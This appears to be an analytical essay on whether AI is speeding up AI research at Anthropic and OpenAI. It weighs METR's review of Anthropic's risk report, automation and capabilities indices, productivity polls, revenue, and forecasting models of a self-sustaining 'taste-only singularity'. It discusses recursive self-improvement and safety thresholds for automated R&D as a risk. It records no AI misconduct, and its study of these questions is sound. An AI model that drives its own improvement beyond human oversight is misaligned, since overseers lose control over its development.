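The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts many benchmarks on one scale. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The estimate depends on the analysis, and other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7, and that METR's is higher because it includes models Anthropic hasn't released. When METR counted models from all developers, it got only 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

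METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace doubled and 80% of the increase came from AI, then without AI Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thinks other factors probably contributed a lot in late 2025. One good idea can make a capabilities index rise faster without any automation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, and attributes it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer.

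Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR to be implying that its full case is stronger than the public one. That may be so, but METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

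The exact figure matters to Anthropic's safety policy. In August the company said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document expressed less certainty, and that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of its indicators. The uncertainty is too large for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to mean much. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company's models had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold.

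### What a benchmark index can't show

Using METR's main figure to judge whether measured outcomes are enough is circular, because METR derived the acceleration from benchmarks. If Anthropic had become much better or worse at something no benchmark tests, the index wouldn't have changed. METR lists the index's focus on verifiable tasks as a reason it may have overestimated the acceleration. It also notes that the index has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects, so the error could go either way.

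The benchmarks are crisp, but the research that raised the scores included fuzzy work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. By Amdahl's law, if AI doubled the pace of the whole process, the parts it didn't speed up can have taken at most half of the original time. If the true speed-up was 1.3, they could have taken up to 77%, and if it was 3, at most a third. So fuzzy decisions can't have been an overwhelming bottleneck to raising benchmark scores, though they might still be one for progress that the benchmarks don't measure.

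A company can also speed up its index by changing what it works on. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) compares the index with pretraining loss, which doesn't depend on reinforcement learning because that comes later. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was responding to OpenAI's proposal that companies agree on common limits based partly on loss. The figures below for OpenAI's models come from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article.

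| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI made almost no progress between GPT-4o and o3 as measured by loss, but a great deal as measured by benchmarks. GPT-4.5 has the best loss in the table but a lower index score than o1 or o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern, with nearly the same loss but index scores of 130 and 140.

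If a company moves half its researchers from pretraining to reinforcement learning on crisp tasks, its index may rise faster without the researchers becoming more productive, because they now work on what the index measures. METR saw internal data on both kinds of training, so it may have been able to adjust for this, but readers of the public version can't.

### How much of the work AI leads

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is meant to measure the work itself rather than its results. It uses a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which lists more than sixty tasks that frontier AI companies do. Economists use the O\*NET database to break US jobs down into tasks, but its entries are far too broad for this purpose. Epoch AI rated each task on its list from 0 to 5. A rating of 3 means AI does large parts of the task under close direction. At 4, AI "leads", completing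 most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves the result. At 5, it needs little or no human involvement.

Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February and 26% in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, but it wasn't fully autonomous in any area. Anthropic calculated these figures from Slack messages and other work records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky.

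Unlike a benchmark, this index can include fuzzy tasks. But it doesn't measure how much faster the work goes, and the same figures are consistent with different speed-ups. If the 26% that Claude leads took no time and everything else stayed the same, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. If the 64% or so on which AI collaborates also took half as long, it would go about 2.4 times as fast. A person can also make all the fuzzy decisions in a task that AI "leads", by choosing what to request and whether to accept the result.

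Epoch AI's list seems well suited to testing whether the least automated tasks are the fuzzy ones, and it divides work more finely where taste is needed, such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe. However, its creators call their ratings quite subjective. Someone who already believes that AI has poor taste will tend to give these tasks low automation ratings, so the ratings can't be evidence for that belief. It would be better to have some people rate how fuzzy each task is and others use work records to rate how far AI has automated it.

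The closest thing to such records is OpenAI's breakdown of the text its coding agents write. Between January and August 2026, the amount of text grew in every category, notably in technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the total. This fits the idea that AI takes over fuzzy work last, although monitoring a run also requires some judgement about whether an odd result is a problem.

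### How often the agents succeed

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* reports that agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

These last two numbers fit poorly with the simple view that AI does well on tasks whose results are easy to measure and badly on those whose results are hard to measure. Code for serving models has some of the clearest measures in the field, such as how many tokens per second a chip produces. It may still be hard to write because it has to work with a great deal of other software.

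In its September account of research inside the company, OpenAI used an AI system to classify task outcomes and included only tasks for which the system could find a "ground truth outcome". There may never be such an outcome when researchers ask an agent which of two directions looks more promising, so the success rates mostly cover tasks with clear outcomes.

A researcher intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. This count doesn't distinguish minor interventions, such as supplying a missing password, from important ones, such as pointing out that a comparison is unfair. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. If each of those agent-days requires even a little judgement from a person, providing it soon fills the person's day.

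### Evidence from outside the benchmarks

Researchers can estimate how much AI helps them, including with fuzzy work. Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considers this very weak evidence, because the answers came from quick Slack polls and an individual's productivity gain isn't the same as the company's. In an earlier review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey for its sample size and framing, and noted that people answer such questions inaccurately.

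Still, a twelvefold gain for individuals isn't as far from a doubling for the company as it looks. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

If researchers really did 12 times as much work with the same R&D compute (the computing power for testing ideas), progress would be 12^0.55 ≈ 3.9 times as fast. To double the pace with the same compute, they would need to do about 3.5 times as much work. So the staff may be overestimating their gain by a factor of about three, but not necessarily six.

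Controlled experiments would be better evidence than polls, and METR has tried running them with software developers. In early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 20% longer on their tasks when they used AI. METR began a larger experiment with newer tools that August, but METR (2026) considers the data unreliable because many developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Those who refused were probably the developers AI helps most, so the experiment probably underestimates the speed-up. Such trials on everyday work are the most direct evidence about tasks that mix crisp and fuzzy parts, but they are getting harder to run as AI becomes more useful.

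The amount of code is easier to measure. Anthropic reported that its code output had increased eightfold by the second quarter of 2026, and Thomas Kwa of METR worked out what this might imply. Suppose researchers originally spent half their time coding. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding could only double the amount of code, because the other work would take as long as before. An eightfold increase therefore means that researchers found uses for extra code, such as testing more ideas.

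How much researchers gained depends on how well extra code can substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute, with an elasticity of 0.5, coding must have become about 23 times faster. Researchers would then have moved most of their time to other work and got about 2.7 times as much done overall. If the elasticity is 1, coding need only have become eight times faster, and the overall gain is almost the same, at about 2.8 times. In both cases, AI helps with the fuzzy part of research only by giving people more time for it. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion, and one worry is that agents may simply write longer code than people do.

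Revenue is another measure that doesn't depend on benchmarks. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But combined growth can speed up even if no company's growth does. OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold each year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold. Their total grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, only because the faster-growing company makes up more of it. Revenue reflects both fuzzy and crisp work, since customers pay for both, but at present it is weak evidence of whether research has accelerated.

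### Research taste in forecasting models

Forecasters have to put a number on research taste to predict AI progress. The AI Futures Model, by the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, treats it as a multiplier on the value of each experiment. In this forecast, progress depends on how many experiments a company can run and how much it gains from each. Better AI systems have better taste, so they gain more from each experiment and help produce still better systems.

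Whether this loop speeds up depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency takes twice as much effective research as the one before. If each doubling also produces models whose taste is three times as good, the next doubling takes only two-thirds as long. If the first doubling takes a year, infinitely many would in theory fit into three years, though physical limits would stop the process in practice. The forecasters call this a "taste-only singularity" because it needs no growth in the number of experiments. If taste improves only 1.5-fold per doubling, each doubling takes a third longer than the last, and progress slows down.

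When Jaffe and Sherburn put their TasteVal results into this model, the chance of a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. These are very large changes for a benchmark with eight tasks, and they depend on several assumptions. Skill at getting more out of 40 hours on one chip has to carry over to frontier research, where one experiment may use thousands of chips. The recent trend, in which the compute multiplier doubles every three months, has to be real and has to last. Experimental taste also has to stand in for taste as a whole, although TasteVal doesn't test the choice of problems.

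The forecast depends heavily on which measure it uses. At the recent rate, the compute multiplier grows 16-fold in a year, while final scores on the same tasks grow less than 1.8-fold. The multiplier is closer to "taste" in the model, since both describe how much a researcher gains from a given number of experiments. But if AI models reach an expert's result sooner without going much beyond it, a forecast based on the multiplier will predict progress that is too fast.

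The lack of scores in real research may be a fairly small problem for the forecast. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the metric on four tasks, the models' multipliers fell by about half. If the multiplier doubles every three months, halving it delays the same level of taste by only three months. Slower growth on tasks without a score would matter more, but the two models they tested show no sign of that. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.0, the multiplier rose eightfold with the metric and ninefold without it. With only two models and four tasks, this result could easily be chance, but the comparison is worth repeating with more of both. It also covers only tasks where people had chosen a metric and hidden it, since the multiplier can't be calculated when people haven't decided what to measure.

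### Whether the feedback loop is strong enough

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues that the feedback loop from better AI to faster research is several times too weak to sustain itself. For example, suppose again that each doubling of software efficiency needs twice as much effective research as the last. If better models raise research output by only 20% each time, about a quarter of the doubling needed, the loop is about four times too weak. Each doubling then takes about 1.7 times as long as the one before, unless the company adds people or chips.

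METR's finding is compatible with this. AI could double Anthropic's pace once and then not raise it further, or the pace could keep rising only because the company buys more chips. A self-sustaining loop would have to keep speeding up without additional chips. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in that conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

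Tadepalli thinks METR gives AI too much credit. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more R&D compute to test their extra ideas. METR's confidence about training compute doesn't rule this out, because experiments are a separate use of chips. If labour and R&D compute grow together, labour accounts for 55% of the gain in the formula above. Applying that share to METR's estimate of 80% leaves about 44% for AI. AI arguably deserves some credit for the extra chips too, since the company wouldn't have bought them without it. But a loop that needs more chips at every step can't run faster than the company can get them.

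Past progress may also exaggerate what research can do with a fixed amount of compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A network design called mixture of experts might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run but four times as efficient in one that uses 100,000 times as much compute. If a company's runs grow that much, it may credit the whole fourfold gain to research, although most of it appeared only because the runs got bigger. Davidson guesses that companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and their runs grow little in that time, so the effect on the case for a feedback loop is small. He wants companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

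Kaplan's claim that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years supports the optimists. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 operations each, and many with far less. If better methods matter more than bigger training runs, faster research can achieve more by itself. But Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to find better methods. When chips limit how many experiments a company can run, writing code faster helps less and less, but choosing better experiments still helps as much as before. Naam's objection is therefore strongest if AI mainly speeds up engineering, and weakest if its experimental taste keeps improving as quickly as it has on TasteVal.
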